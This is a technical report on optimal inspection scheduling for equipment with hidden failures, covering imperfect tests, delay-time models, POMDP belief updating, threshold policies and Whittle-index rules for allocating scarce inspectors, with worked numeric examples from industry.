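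Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, calculated schedules for a protective device in a soft-drink factory. The best interval was 410 time units with perfect tests and 687 with a 20% false-alarm rate. When they also raised the miss rate to 60%, the best interval fell to 449. Raz found that the cost changes little near its minimum, whether inspections are perfect or can err.

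When tests are poor, it can also be worth replacing a device that does not age, which would be a waste if tests were perfect. Berrade and colleagues give an example in which the test misses 90% of failures and downtime is very expensive. The best policy is to replace the device at every visit, at intervals of a twentieth of its mean life, because only replacement ensures that it works. This assumes that the spares are good. If 30% are weak, false alarms put so many weak parts into service that the device can be less reliable than with no maintenance.

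### Tests that do harm

Golay lists wear, new defects and mistakes in returning a device to service among the harmful effects of testing. A technician might, for example, forget to reopen a valve in a cooling line. If each test has probability a of leaving a good device dead until the next test finds the damage, the device's unavailability is about a + λT/2. With a at 1%, yearly tests of HSE's valve give 1.8% and monthly tests 1.1%. No schedule would reach level 2, and testing much more often than once a year achieves little.

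Thomas McWilliams and Harry Martz combined this error with misses in a 1980 paper, *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval*. They found that the best interval lengthens as harmful tests become more common and shortens as misses become more common. In their 1981 paper, *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, they added faulty repairs and an alarm that immediately announces some failures. They gave each type of error a probability of about 1%, a typical figure for nuclear plants. The best interval depended most on the chance that a test leaves the system dead, and only slightly on the chance of a miss.

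One reason is that in the example the failure rate rises with age and a proper repair makes the system as good as new. If a test leaves the system dead, the next test usually leads to such a repair. Frequent errors of this kind therefore keep the system young, so it needs fewer tests. Adding an alarm that caught 99% of failures roughly quadrupled the best interval between tests but reduced unavailability by only about 30%, because the alarm did not catch systems that a test had left dead.

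Damage that the next test cannot find puts a firmer lower limit on the interval. Suppose each partial test of HSE's valve has a 0.1% chance of causing damage that only the full test, done every four years, will reveal. Such damage lasts two years on average. With a partial test every T years, it adds 0.002/T to the unavailability, while the failures that partial tests can find add 0.0045T. The sum is lowest when T is eight months. Partial testing more often than about every six weeks leaves the valve dead for more of the time than no partial testing.

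Time out of service has a similar effect, as it did for the hospital generator. If a test of Golay's device takes 25 hours and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair, testing it every 716 hours minimizes unavailability.

A backup device gives less protection if the same technician tests it and the main device. Golay compares two generators, either of which is enough in an emergency. If λT is 0.1, both are dead 0.33% of the time when their tests coincide and 0.21% when the tests are half an interval apart. A 1% chance that a technician makes the same mistake on both would exceed either figure. Apostolakis and Bansal allowed for this in 1977, in *The effect of human error on the availability*, by making the chance of an error depend on how many components had just gone through the same tests.

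### Defects that come before failures

Some devices become detectably worse before they fail. In the delay-time model, first developed by A. H. Christer, a device is good, then defective, then failed. A defective valve, for example, leaks a little when shut but would still do its job. The delay time is the time from the defect to the failure. A test during this time can find the defect and prevent the failure.

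Suppose the delay time varies exponentially around a mean m. A defect that arises a time u before the next test lasts until that test without becoming a failure with probability e^(−u/m). Since u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, perfect tests catch a share

(m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

of defects in time. With a mean delay of one year, tests every six months catch 79% and tests every two years 43%. If each six-monthly test misses half of the defects, the share falls from 79% to 56%.

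Cavalcante and colleagues apply this model to the utility-network valve. Defects typically appear after about ten years and become failures a year later on average. The test gives a false alarm on 10% of good valves and misses 20% of defects and 10% of failures. The owner also replaces the valve at a fixed age. The table shows their results converted to dollars and years.

| Test quality | Interval between tests | Age at planned replacement | Cost per year |
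|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.85 | 10.2 | $424 |
| All three errors | 1.61 | 6.4 | $536 |
| No false alarms | 0.79 | 8.7 | $462 |
| No missed failures | 1.45 | 7.2 | $520 |
| 20% false alarms | 2.03 | 6.1 | $572 |
| Replacement by age alone | – | 4.7 | $576 |

The errors raise the cost by 26%, mostly because of false alarms. Once the false-alarm rate reaches 20%, testing saves only $4 a year over replacing the valve every 4.7 years regardless of its condition, so testing stops being worthwhile at about that rate. Even at the original error rates, the owner should not test between replacements if defects appear at a predictable enough age.

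Planned replacement also changes how the owner should respond to missed failures. Without it, raising the share of failures that the test misses from zero to 20% shortens the best interval between tests from 1.0 to 0.9 years, because only another test can find what the last one missed. With planned replacement, the same change lengthens the best interval from 1.45 to 1.91 years and brings the replacement forward by a year and a half, so the owner relies less on the poor test and more on new valves.

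Cavalcante and colleagues estimate that waiting for a second bad result before replacing the valve raises costs by about 40% if the test never gives false alarms. They did not work out the case with false alarms, where a second test would be more useful.

In *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed*, the order of events is reversed, and the system fails before it shows symptoms. A test can then save only the time left until the symptoms appear.

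### Two intervals from industry

Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, in *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, used figures from Airbus to schedule checks of a pressure relief valve. The valve fails once in 5,000 flight hours on average and is needed every 900. A check costs $15. Restoring a failed valve costs $60 if a check finds the failure and $150 if it is discovered when the valve is needed. For a fleet of ten aircraft, the cheapest interval between checks is 500 flight hours, at about $0.19 per flight hour. The airline's limit on unscheduled repairs would allow up to 1,700 hours, so cost determines the interval.

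The result depends heavily on the assumption that $15 pays for checks on all ten aircraft. If each aircraft's check cost $15, never checking would be cheapest under the same equations, because finding a failure early saves only $90. The λT/2 rule is also a poor guide for this valve, since demands are frequent enough to reveal many failures before the next check.

Mateus and colleagues studied a sensor that warns a Portuguese electric utility of trouble in a critical machine. They simulated inspection intervals from 30 to 300 hours. Cost was lowest at 120 hours, but the machine's availability kept improving as the interval got shorter. They asked the utility's decision-maker how to weigh availability against cost, and the answers made 90 hours the best compromise, as it was for any weight on availability between 35% and 82%. Because these preferences came from direct questions and not from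 the utility's existing schedule, the result could be used to judge that schedule.

The study assumes that inspections are perfect and take no time, which helps explain why shorter intervals always improved availability. Mateus and colleagues expect that inspection errors would generally shorten the best interval. Misses do shorten it when testing is the only protection, but the valve studies show that false alarms lengthen it.

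### Glances and thorough checks

The formula for misses also applies to a person watching a gauge. Suppose a thorough check takes six seconds and finds every failure, and the best interval is one minute. A glance takes one second but misses a failure half the time, since people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. If the only drawback of a look is the time it takes, the best interval between glances is 14 seconds. This takes up 7% of the operator's time instead of 10%, and the mean detection delay falls from 30 seconds to 21. With a miss rate of one half, glances are the better choice if they take less than a third as long as a thorough check. But an operator who glances only once a minute takes 90 seconds on average to detect a failure.

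Frequent glances lose their advantage if the operator keeps missing the same failures. With a detection window of 40 seconds, a thorough check every minute catches two-thirds of failures in time. Glances every 14 seconds catch 86% if each has an independent chance of success, but only 50% if the operator overlooks the same half of failures every time. In that case the operator also needs some thorough checks, however frequent the glances are.

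## A production machine judged by what it produces

The owner of a production machine can look for signs of failure in what it makes, whereas the owner of a standby generator learns nothing about its condition between tests. Suppose a machine cuts gears one at a time, and nobody can see the cutter without stopping the machine and opening it. A broken cutter leaves rough edges more often than a good one, but a good one sometimes does too. A rough gear is therefore only a hint that the machine has failed, and the owner has to decide whether it justifies a check.

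Operations researchers treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the machine's next condition depends only on its present condition and on what the owner does. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) compares the situation to a frog jumping between lily pads in fog. The frog cannot see which pad it is on, but it can gather information before the next jump. Machine maintenance was one of the first uses of these models, according to Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications*. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) use it to illustrate their solution method in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*.

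### From a hint to a belief

The states in a POMDP of the gear machine are "working" and "failed". The owner's possible actions are to keep running the machine, check it, or repair it. After each gear, the owner observes whether it is smooth or rough. The model also includes the costs, the chance of each change of state, and the chance of each observation in each state.

Let one step be the cutting of one gear, and let b be the owner's belief that the machine has failed. The belief changes twice in a step. First, the machine may fail before it cuts the gear, which raises the belief to

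b⁺ = b + λ(1 − b)

Then the owner looks at the gear. If a failed machine produces what the owner sees with probability h, and a working machine with probability g, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = h·b⁺ / [h·b⁺ + g(1 − b⁺)]

The second update is easier to calculate using odds, the probability that the machine has failed divided by the probability that it works. The owner multiplies the odds by h/g, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the machine has failed than if it works.

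Monahan cites a proof that the belief contains everything in the machine's history that matters for the decision. The owner can therefore keep one number instead of a record of which gears were rough and when. With more than two states, the owner keeps one probability per state.

### Running on, checking or repairing

The best action depends on what each one costs now and on the position it leaves the owner in afterwards. Let V(b) be the lowest expected cost from now on when the belief is b. As before, a check costs c and a failed machine loses k per step. A repair costs r, and δ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs a little less weight. If checks and repairs take no time, V(b) is the smallest of three amounts:

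run on: k·b⁺ + δ × (average of V over the possible new beliefs)

check: c + r·b + V(0)

repair: r + V(0)

The average in the first line weights each new belief by the probability of the gear that leads to it. In the second line, the owner pays for the check, pays for a repair if the check finds a failure, and starts again from a belief of zero. V appears on both sides of this dynamic-programming equation, so a computer solves it by assuming that one step remains, then two, then three, until the answers barely change.

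The last two lines imply that repairing without looking is cheaper than checking once the belief exceeds 1 − c/r. If a check costs $110 and a repair costs $1,000, that threshold is 89%.

### With and without hints

If the owner can learn nothing about the machine from the gears, h equals g and the second update leaves the belief unchanged. The belief n steps after a check that finds the machine working is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, regardless of what the machine produces. Suppose the machine fails with probability 0.01 per step and the owner checks when the belief reaches 10%. The belief is 9.6% after ten steps and 10.5% after eleven, so the owner checks every eleven steps. A fixed interval is the special case of the POMDP in which observations between checks carry no information about the system's state.

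The threshold of 10% corresponds to a check cost of $110 and a loss of $200 on each gear from a failed machine. With those figures, the cheapest fixed interval between checks is eleven steps, and the square-root rule gives 10.5. *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* also covers a machine without hints, but there the owner earns revenue only for time in which the machine is known to have been working. A check that finds the machine working therefore earns the owner revenue for the whole period since the last check.

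Now suppose that a failed machine is five times as likely as a working one to produce a rough gear, and that a rough gear appears when the owner's belief that the machine has failed is 5%, about halfway to the scheduled check. The odds of failure rise from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, so the belief becomes 5/24, or about 21%. That is about twice the threshold, so the owner should check at once, although the machine will still be working about four times in five.

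The exact ratio matters little here. If the machine is believed to have a 5% probability of having failed, any observation more than 2.1 times as likely from a failed machine as from a working one raises that probability above 10%.

Smooth gears are also evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a failed machine makes a gear that isn't smooth, which the ratio of five does not determine. The table shows the belief after an unbroken run of smooth gears in two cases with this ratio.

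| Gears since the last check | No hints | Rough gears: 2% if working, 10% if failed | Rough gears: 10% if working, 50% if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| 27 | 23.8% | 10.0% | 1.3% |

In the 2% and 10% case, smooth gears postpone the check from the eleventh gear to the twenty-seventh. A rough gear brings the check forward, unless it is one of the first two gears since the last check, when the belief that the machine has failed is still too low. In the 10% and 50% case, a failed machine spoils about half its gears, so a run of smooth ones is strong evidence that the machine works. Without a rough gear, the belief never gets near the threshold, so the owner checks only after rough gears.

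With the weaker hints, the owner checks about every 21 steps on average, and a failed machine cuts about 7.5 gears before a check finds the failure. A fixed interval of 21 steps needs the same number of checks, but the failed machine cuts 11.4 gears. A fixed interval of 11 steps reduces this to 6.1 gears but needs almost twice as many checks. The owner makes repairs about equally often with hints or a fixed schedule. Excluding repairs, checks and bad gears cost $21.60 per step on the best fixed schedule and $19.40 with hints, a saving of 10%. *Warnings of Malfunction* compares scheduled maintenance with maintenance prompted by signals from the machine or its products, and its numerical examples also show significant savings from using the appropriate policy.

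The hints also lower the best threshold slightly, to between 8% and 9%, and moving to it saves another 2%. As with the generator, the cost changes little near its minimum.

These savings depend on knowing g and h, which a fixed schedule doesn't require. The owner can estimate them from past checks, but if most of those checks followed rough gears, the estimate of how often a failed machine makes rough gears will be too high, because the owner rarely learned the machine's state when the gears were smooth. A few checks at random times would correct this.

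The update also assumes that each gear is independent evidence. Three rough gears in a row raise the belief from 5% to 88%. If a single bad bar of steel caused all three, the second and third add nothing, and the belief should be about 22%. Cassandra points out that a machine whose parts are all in order can produce a faulty product for many reasons. A cause that lasts for several products can mislead this calculation because it looks exactly like a failure.

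### When a single threshold is enough

A person can follow a threshold policy without solving any equations, so it is useful to know when such a policy is optimal. In 1965, Howard Taylor found a counterexample showing that one such policy, described by Girshick and Rubin in 1952, is not always optimal. The policy seems natural for a machine that the owner can run, check or repair. The owner runs the machine when the probability that it is faulty is low, checks it when the probability is moderate, and repairs it without checking when the probability is high.

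*Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross, 1968), a report that became a journal article in 1971, studies a machine with two states, good and bad. The owner learns the state only by testing a finished item, which reveals it exactly. Ross proved that the best policy has at most four bands. As the belief that the machine is bad rises, the owner keeps producing without checking, then checks, then possibly produces without checking again, then repairs.

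The proof uses the shape of V, the lowest expected cost, which never bends upward when plotted against the belief. The cost of checking is a straight line, because it is an average of the cost if the machine works and the cost if it has failed, weighted by the belief. V never lies above this line, because the owner can always choose to check. If V touches the line at two beliefs, it must follow the line between them, because it would have to bend upward to dip below the line and return. The beliefs at which checking is best therefore form a single interval. The same argument applies to repairing, whose cost is a flat line, and that interval extends up to certainty that the machine has failed.

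The argument allows a gap between the two bands. Where the lines for checking and repairing cross, the lower of the two forms a peak, and running on may cost less than either action near it.

Ross gives an example in which a failed machine loses $4 a step, a check costs $6, a repair costs $10 and a working machine fails with probability 0.1 per step. Each action takes a step, and eight steps remain. The owner should keep running the machine without checking it if the probability that it has failed is below 40.4%, check it between 40.4% and 48.9%, run it without checking again between 48.9% and 52.1%, and repair it above 52.1%.

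When there is a 50% chance that the machine has failed, the expected cost is $19.13 if it runs for one more step and is then repaired, $19.18 if it is checked now, and $19.22 if it is repaired now. Checking is poor value here because half the time it leads to a repair anyway. Delaying the repair loses $2 on average in the next step, but saves $2.09 because the repaired machine has one less step in which to fail again.

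An owner who ignored the extra band and went straight from checking to repairing would add at most 0.3% to the expected cost, a difference of cents. The example also depends on the end date. If the same machine ran indefinitely, the cheapest policy would be to repair it after every eight items without ever checking it. Ross's result corrects the theory, but it is a weak reason to give up a simple rule in practice.

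A single threshold is optimal if the owner has only two choices, to keep running or to check and repair whatever the check finds. The beliefs at which checking is best still form one band. If a repair is worth making at all, the band includes certainty of failure, so it runs from some threshold up to certainty. This applies to the generator, and to the gear machine as long as the belief stays below 89%. *A Note on Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration* shows that a two-action, two-state problem can be solved by searching over one number, without dynamic programming.

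In Ross's model, the owner should never repair if r is at least k/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). When δ is close to 1, this threshold is about k/λ, the loss over an average working life, which is $20,000 for the gear machine. The generator models gave almost the same threshold.

The four bands remain the same when the products give imperfect information about the machine's state, as long as a check reveals that state for certain. Monahan credits this extension to White, whose *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* treats imperfect observations during both production and inspection. *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information (1976)* finds at most four bands even for a machine that deteriorates through several stages and never recovers by itself, given a further condition on how wear progresses.

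The best policy can be more complicated when checks can be wrong. Monahan studied a related problem in which a person watches a reward that switches at random between a good and a bad value. At each step the person can take the reward, wait, or pay for a test of its current value. With a perfect test, the best policy again has at most four bands. With an imperfect one it can have six, alternating between waiting and testing before the person takes the reward. White later found conditions that guarantee simple thresholds with imperfect observations, but Monahan calls the new condition difficult to interpret. Monahan also suggests that simple policies may be good enough when the optimal one is complicated, but left the question for further research. Ross's example, in which only a few cents are at stake, supports this suggestion, though it is only one example.

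The same two-state model suits other hidden failures. Monahan describes a version by Robert Kaplan in which a department whose costs may have gone out of control replaces the machine, and the manager decides when to step in. The best policy in that version is a single threshold. John Hughes used Ross's model to time internal audits.

All of these results assume the failure rate λ is known. The owner can estimate it from past checks, as with the generator. Ross also shows how an owner who is unsure of λ can keep a probability distribution for it alongside the belief and update both. This is the correct treatment, but the owner then has to track a whole distribution instead of just one number.

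### The cost of an exact answer

For one machine with two states, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and a computer today can calculate V at a thousand values of it almost instantly. The computation becomes much harder with more states. If the machine has ten states, describing the belief takes nine numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10¹⁸ points.

Smallwood and Sondik proved that if a finite number of steps remain, V consists of straight pieces (flat pieces, with more than two states). A finite list of lines therefore represents V exactly, without the loss of accuracy between points that comes with a grid. In Ross's example, V is one line with two steps left, and has three pieces with seven left and four with eight left.

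In the worst case the list grows much faster. Each new line combines an action with one existing line for each possible observation. With three actions and two observations, L lines can become as many as 3L². Starting from one line, that gives 3, then 27, then 2,187, and over 14 million after four steps. Most of these lines are never the cheapest at any belief, and the algorithm can discard them, but identifying them also takes computation. Monahan wrote in 1982 that the number of lines could quickly exceed the storage of any existing computer. One early algorithm took 110 seconds to find a single threshold for a problem with two states and two actions.

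*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* concluded that exact methods work only for the smallest models, while approximations are precise enough for some problems of realistic size. Cassandra thought this complexity had mostly confined the models to research journals. Loren Platzman's approximation limits the decision-maker to a fixed amount of memory, so the policy depends on a few recent observations and actions. More recent "point-based" methods compute V only at beliefs that the system is likely to reach. For the gear machine, those beliefs would lie between 0 and about 38%. A rough gear raises a belief just below the threshold to that upper limit, and a check or repair then resets it.

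The problem is harder for an owner with several machines. With twenty gear machines and one inspector, the owner has a separate belief about each machine, and the right time to check one depends on the other nineteen. Restless bandits, the models for many systems and few inspectors, simplify this by assigning a separate value to checking each machine.

### Choosing the next look in advance

The owner can also reduce the computation by deciding at each inspection when to do the next one. If an inspection reveals the state exactly and the system gives no hints in between, the owner's belief about the state depends only on what the last inspection showed and how long ago it was. The owner then needs only a waiting time for each state, rather than a policy that covers every possible belief.

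The idea is old. Monahan describes a 1962 model by Morton Klein, *Inspection—Maintenance—Replacement Schedules Under Markovian Deterioration*, with decisions of the form "repair now, but do not inspect in the next m periods". Klein solved it by linear programming. In 2021, Huang and Zhu, in *Self-Triggered Markov Decision Processes*, gave a general version for any system in which each look has a price. Their policy picks an action a and a waiting time n together, keeps to the action until the wait is over, and then looks again. If x is the state that the last look revealed, the lowest expected cost is

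V(x) = min over a and n of the average of [cost of the next n steps + δⁿ × (price of a look + V(new state))]

Suppose the gear machine has a middle stage, in which the cutter is worn but still good enough. A new cutter becomes worn with probability 0.02 per step, and a worn one breaks with probability 0.05 per step. If the owner wants to inspect again when the chance of a break reaches 10%, the wait is 18 steps after finding a new cutter but only three after finding a worn one. An owner who inspects at a fixed interval can't adjust the wait to the cutter's condition.

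Huang and Zhu tested their method on a simulated traveller crossing a small grid of cells, and allowed at most six moves between looks. When looking carried no penalty, the best policy was to look after every move. For every penalty they tried, the computation converged within 25 rounds.

They also propose a second policy for people who would rather not assign a cost to each inspection. It finds the longest interval that keeps the total cost within a chosen factor of the lowest possible. This is close to what someone judging another person's checking would want, since it separates harmless delays from costly ones. For the gear machine without hints, the best interval is 11 steps, but an owner who accepts a cost 10% above the minimum can wait up to 17. Checking every 15 steps is therefore not optimal, but it does little harm.

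But a waiting time fixed in advance ignores anything that happens during the wait. The gear machine's owner can combine the two approaches by planning the next check for the twenty-seventh gear and checking sooner if a rough one appears. Huang and Zhu's equation does not cover this, because their decision-maker sees nothing between checks.

### Smallwood's instrument monitor

Richard D. Smallwood of Stanford University, who wrote the 1973 paper on POMDPs with Edward Sondik, almost certainly also wrote a 1967 paper on how people monitor instruments, since the name and university match. A 1966 report by Senders and colleagues has an appendix by Smallwood, "now at Stanford". It begins with models in which an observer's eyes move from one dial to the next with fixed probabilities, whatever the dials show.

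Smallwood (1967), in *Internal Models and the Human Instrument Monitor*, replaced the fixed probabilities with reasoning. The paper assumes that the operator uses an internal model of the environment to keep an "information state" up to date, and then acts in the best way given that state. This kind of information state is also central to a POMDP. In 1971, Smallwood published a two-state POMDP of teaching, in which the hidden state is whether a student has learned the answer and the observations are the student's responses.

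In the monitoring model that Baron and Kleinman (1968) describe in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, the operator knows roughly how each pointer tends to move, including its speed, and uses this to forecast where each one is now. The operator estimates from these forecasts the probability that each instrument is past its limit, and looks at the one with the highest probability. Shifting attention takes 0.1 seconds. Reading the dial takes longer when the pointer is near a limit, because the operator then needs a more precise reading.

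Smallwood compared the model with data from Senders's simple dial-watching experiment, and the results were encouraging. Baron and Kleinman warn that the experiment was too specialized to support conclusions about real operators. They also note that the model leaves out how an operator's control actions affect where to look.

The 1967 model is a poor standard for how often to check for a more basic reason, which is that the only drawback it assigns to looking at one instrument is the time taken from the others. It can determine which instrument the operator should look at next, but an operator with a single gauge would watch it constantly. The 1973 framework can include a check cost and a loss from failure, which determine when the operator can safely do something else.

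Greenstein and Rouse, in *A Model of Human Event Detection in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations*, did include costs. Eight participants watched plots of nine simulated processes and reported any that had become abnormal, which showed as gradually increasing noise. They earned more points for early detection and lost points for false alarms. In the model, a participant turns features of the plot, such as large jumps and reversals, into a probability that something has gone wrong. The participant reports a failure when the odds exceed a threshold:

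(value of a correct "no" + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a correct "yes" + cost of a miss)

This is a threshold policy on a belief, and on the third trial it matched most participants closely. But Greenstein and Rouse adjusted each participant's threshold to improve the match, instead of calculating it from the points on offer. The close match suggests that people do something like weighing hints against a threshold, but it doesn't show whether their thresholds were too high or too low for the scoring rules. Testing that requires a threshold calculated from the points alone.

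## Many devices and too few inspectors

The owner of a single generator can pay for every check that is worth its cost. A maintenance department usually has a fixed number of technicians, so checking one device leaves them less time for the others.

Suppose a department has N devices with hidden failures and can check M of them in each period. Device i has failure rate λᵢ and loss rate kᵢ. A check reveals whether a device has failed, and the technician repairs a failed one at once. The department wants to choose which M devices to check in each period to minimize the long-run average loss per hour.

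If inspectors learn nothing about a device between checks, their belief about it depends only on the time since its last check, so a list of N waiting times describes a pool of N devices. If each of twenty devices can go unchecked for anything from 1 to 100 periods, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible lists, and dynamic programming would have to find the best choice for each one.

The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way around this in 1988. He called such problems restless bandits, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In the older bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several machines to play, and the others stay as they were. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, recounts how Gittins and Jones solved it. They gave each machine a number that depends on that machine alone, and proved that always playing the machine with the highest number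 is optimal. The result no longer holds for restless machines, which keep changing when they are not played. Standby generators are restless because they can fail whether or not anyone inspects them.

### From a hard limit to a price per check

Whittle's method starts by loosening the limit so that the department need only average M checks per period over the long run, instead of making M in every period. Any schedule that meets the hard limit also meets the average one, so the lowest possible loss under the average limit is never higher than under the hard limit. Researchers can use that loss as a lower bound to judge a schedule when they can't compute the true optimum.

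The next step replaces the average limit with a price. The department may make as many checks as it likes but pays P for each. If P is close to zero, it checks everything all the time, and as P rises it checks less. At some price it chooses to make M checks per period on average, so the price has the same effect as the limit. Mathematicians call P a Lagrange multiplier, and economists call it a shadow price. Whittle described it, equivalently, as a subsidy for leaving a device alone.

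When a price per check replaces the limit, checking one device no longer leaves fewer checks for the others. The total cost is a sum of N parts, each of which depends on one device, so the department can solve each part separately. Each part is the generator problem again, with P as the check cost. For twenty devices, the department solves twenty small problems instead of one with 10⁴⁰ states.

To apply the hard limit again, the department works out for each device the highest price at which checking it now would still be worthwhile. This price is the device's Whittle index. In each period, the department checks the M devices with the highest indexes. The rule solves the priced problem exactly, but it is only a heuristic for the original problem, meaning it usually works well but may not give the best answer.

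The index makes sense only if a device that isn't worth checking at one price isn't worth checking at any higher price. A device with this property is called indexable. Formally, as the price rises, the set of states in which the device is best left alone must grow from none to all without losing any. A device could in principle lack this property, because a higher price also changes what the owner will do later. A check now could become attractive because it saves several expensive checks in the future.

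### The index of a device that a check restores

The index has a simple formula for a device that has a constant failure rate λ and gives no sign of its state between checks. Let b(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) be the probability that the device has failed t hours after its last check, and let L(t) be the expected loss over those t hours. If the owner pays P for each check and checks every T hours, the expected cost per hour is (P + L(T))/T.

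As with the factory generator, the time to check is when the expected loss from waiting longer, k·b(T) per hour, has risen to the average cost per hour:

k·b(T) = (P + L(T))/T

Solving for P gives the price at which T hours is exactly the right time to check. The index t hours after the last check is therefore

W(t) = t·k·b(t) − L(t)

The expected loss L(t) is k times the area under b, which is k(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ). Substituting this gives

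W(t) = (k/λ)(1 − (1 + λt)e^(−λt))

When λt is small, this is about kλt²/2, which is the square-root rule for a single generator solved for the check cost.

The index is zero just after a check and rises until the next one. A higher price per check therefore always means a longer wait, so the device is indexable. The index levels off at k/λ, the loss over an average working life. As with a single generator, a check that costs more than this is never worthwhile.

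In *Dynamic Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Cyber Networks*, Liu and Zhao (2011) studied the same problem for computers under attack. A security team can probe K of N network components at a time. It repairs any that an intruder has taken over and patches the rest, so every probe resets the component. Liu and Zhao proved that such components are indexable whatever the pattern of attacks over time, and derived a formula for the index that covers constant failure rates. The formula uses discrete time steps and assumes that a repair takes one step. As the steps become shorter, it approaches the expression above.

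If all the devices are alike, the one that has waited longest has the highest index, so the technicians can visit them in rotation without knowing λ or k. Liu and Zhao proved that the index policy is optimal for identical components over any finite period. Liu, Weber and Zhao (2011), in *Indexability and whittle index for restless bandit problems involving reset processes*, extended the result to a general class of systems in which attention restarts the process. For identical devices, the index policy is the same as the "myopic" policy of going wherever the immediate benefit is greatest.

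A check may cost money as well as take a technician's time. The department then subtracts this cost from each device's index and skips any device for which the result is negative, even if that leaves a technician idle.

### A reliable device that needs more checks

Applying the formula above to two devices invented for this report shows how the index weighs reliability against loss. Device A fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, and each hour of undetected failure costs $10. Device B fails at a rate of only 0.001 per hour, but each hour of undetected failure costs $200.

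The product kλ is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. By the square-root rule, B should therefore get √2, or about 1.4, times as many checks as A. The exact formula gives these intervals:

| Price per check | Hours between checks of A | Hours between checks of B | Checks of B for each check of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| $10 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| $100 | 53 | 32 | 1.7 |
| $500 | 168 | 72 | 2.3 |
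| $1,000 | never | 103 | – |

B's share of checks grows as checks become scarcer. A's index can't exceed $1,000, because A works for only 100 hours on average after a check and each of those hours is worth $10. If the department has so few technicians that a check is worth more than $1,000 elsewhere, it should not check A. Months without a check of A are therefore not by themselves evidence of neglect.

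At a price of $10, A has a 14% chance of having failed when its check falls due, while B has a 1% chance. Always checking the device most likely to have failed can therefore give the wrong order. Suppose A has gone unchecked for 30 hours and B for 20. A has a 26% chance of having failed and B has a 2% chance, but B comes first because its index is $39 and A's is $37. The short formula kλt²/2 puts A first, with $45 for A and $40 for B, because it overstates the index when λt is not small.

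Now suppose these are the only two devices, and the one technician can check one device every ten hours. Under the average limit, the best intervals are 25.3 hours for A and 16.5 for B. The price is $27 and the expected loss is $2.81 an hour. The technician can't follow those intervals exactly, because checks are possible only every ten hours. When A has gone 20 hours without a check and B has gone 10, their indexes are $17.50 and $9.90, so the technician checks A. Ten hours later, A's index is $4.70 and B's is $39.50, so the technician checks B. The technician keeps alternating between them, at an expected loss of $2.92 an hour.

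That is 4% above the lower bound, and no other order does better. In this small pool, B therefore gets no more checks than A. With a hundred of each device and ten checks an hour, the technicians could keep much closer to the ideal intervals, and each B would get about 1.5 times as many checks as each A.

At a price of $27 a check, a department that could buy extra checks for $15 each should buy them. The price can also be used to value the checker's time independently of the checker's own behavior, because in a pool it depends on the failure and loss rates of the other devices and on the number of checks available. The same is true if the scarce resource is a supervisor's attention.

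The analyst also needs less information about losses, because doubling every device's loss rate doubles every index and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the limit on checks is always binding, the department needs to know only that an hour without B causes twenty times the loss of an hour without A.

### What simpler rules cost

A department may not need an index. It could instead give every device the same number of checks, or always check the device with the highest current expected loss, k·b(t).

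If failures between checks are rare, a device checked every T hours loses about aT per hour, where a = kλ/2. Suppose the department can make m checks an hour in total. With equal intervals, each device waits N/m hours, and the total loss is

N × (sum of all a)/m

If the department always checks the device with the highest current loss, each interval is inversely proportional to a. The intervals differ, but every device then loses the same amount per hour, and the total loss is again N × (sum of all a)/m. Going after the largest current loss is thus no better than treating all the devices alike. It gives the worst devices too many checks, just as equal intervals give them too few. The index policy makes the intervals inversely proportional to √a, for a total loss of

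(sum of all √a)²/m

For devices A and B, either simple rule costs about 3% more than the index policy would in a large pool. If their values of kλ differed by a factor of 100 instead of two, the simple rules would cost 67% more. The index policy is therefore much better than the simple rules only when the devices in a pool are very different. When they are similar, inspecting them in turn would do almost no harm.

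### Tests on electricity switches and railways

The most detailed test on hidden failures concerns devices that reduce a customer's electricity use when demand is high. Most of them can receive a signal from the electricity company but can't send one back, so the company doesn't know when one has stopped working. It usually sends a crew to check the devices at regular intervals. *A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices* (Abad and Iyengar, 2014) cites an estimate that undiscovered failures reduce the benefit of programmes that use these devices by 20–30%. A company with a million customers, a tenth of whom take part, loses about $1.7 million in revenue.

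The customer's meter provides some evidence of whether the device works. Consumption should drop when the company sends a signal to a working device, though ordinary variation can hide the drop. Abad and Iyengar update the belief after each signal, as the gear machine's owner does after each gear. They proved that the best policy for a single device is a threshold on the belief, and that the devices are indexable.

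In their example, a device has a 5% chance of failing between one signal and the next, and a visit costs as much as a working device saves over three signals. The company should send a crew only when the probability that the device still works falls to about 16%. This threshold policy is worth 25% to 34% more than the best fixed schedule, which is a visit every 18 signals, depending on how noisy the meter readings are. Hints from the gears saved the owner of the gear machine only about 10%, but a meter gives ten readings during each signal, and together they are stronger evidence than one rough gear.

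Abad and Iyengar then simulated 100 devices and five crews. They compared the index policy with the optimum for a company that learns each device's true state after every signal, because nobody can compute the optimal policy for a pool that size when the states are hidden. When the noise varied across devices but averaged about the size of the drop in consumption, the index policy came within 3.95% of this optimum. In the noisiest case the gap was 7.9%. Against a company that always knows every device's state, the gaps were 6.9% and 10.8%.

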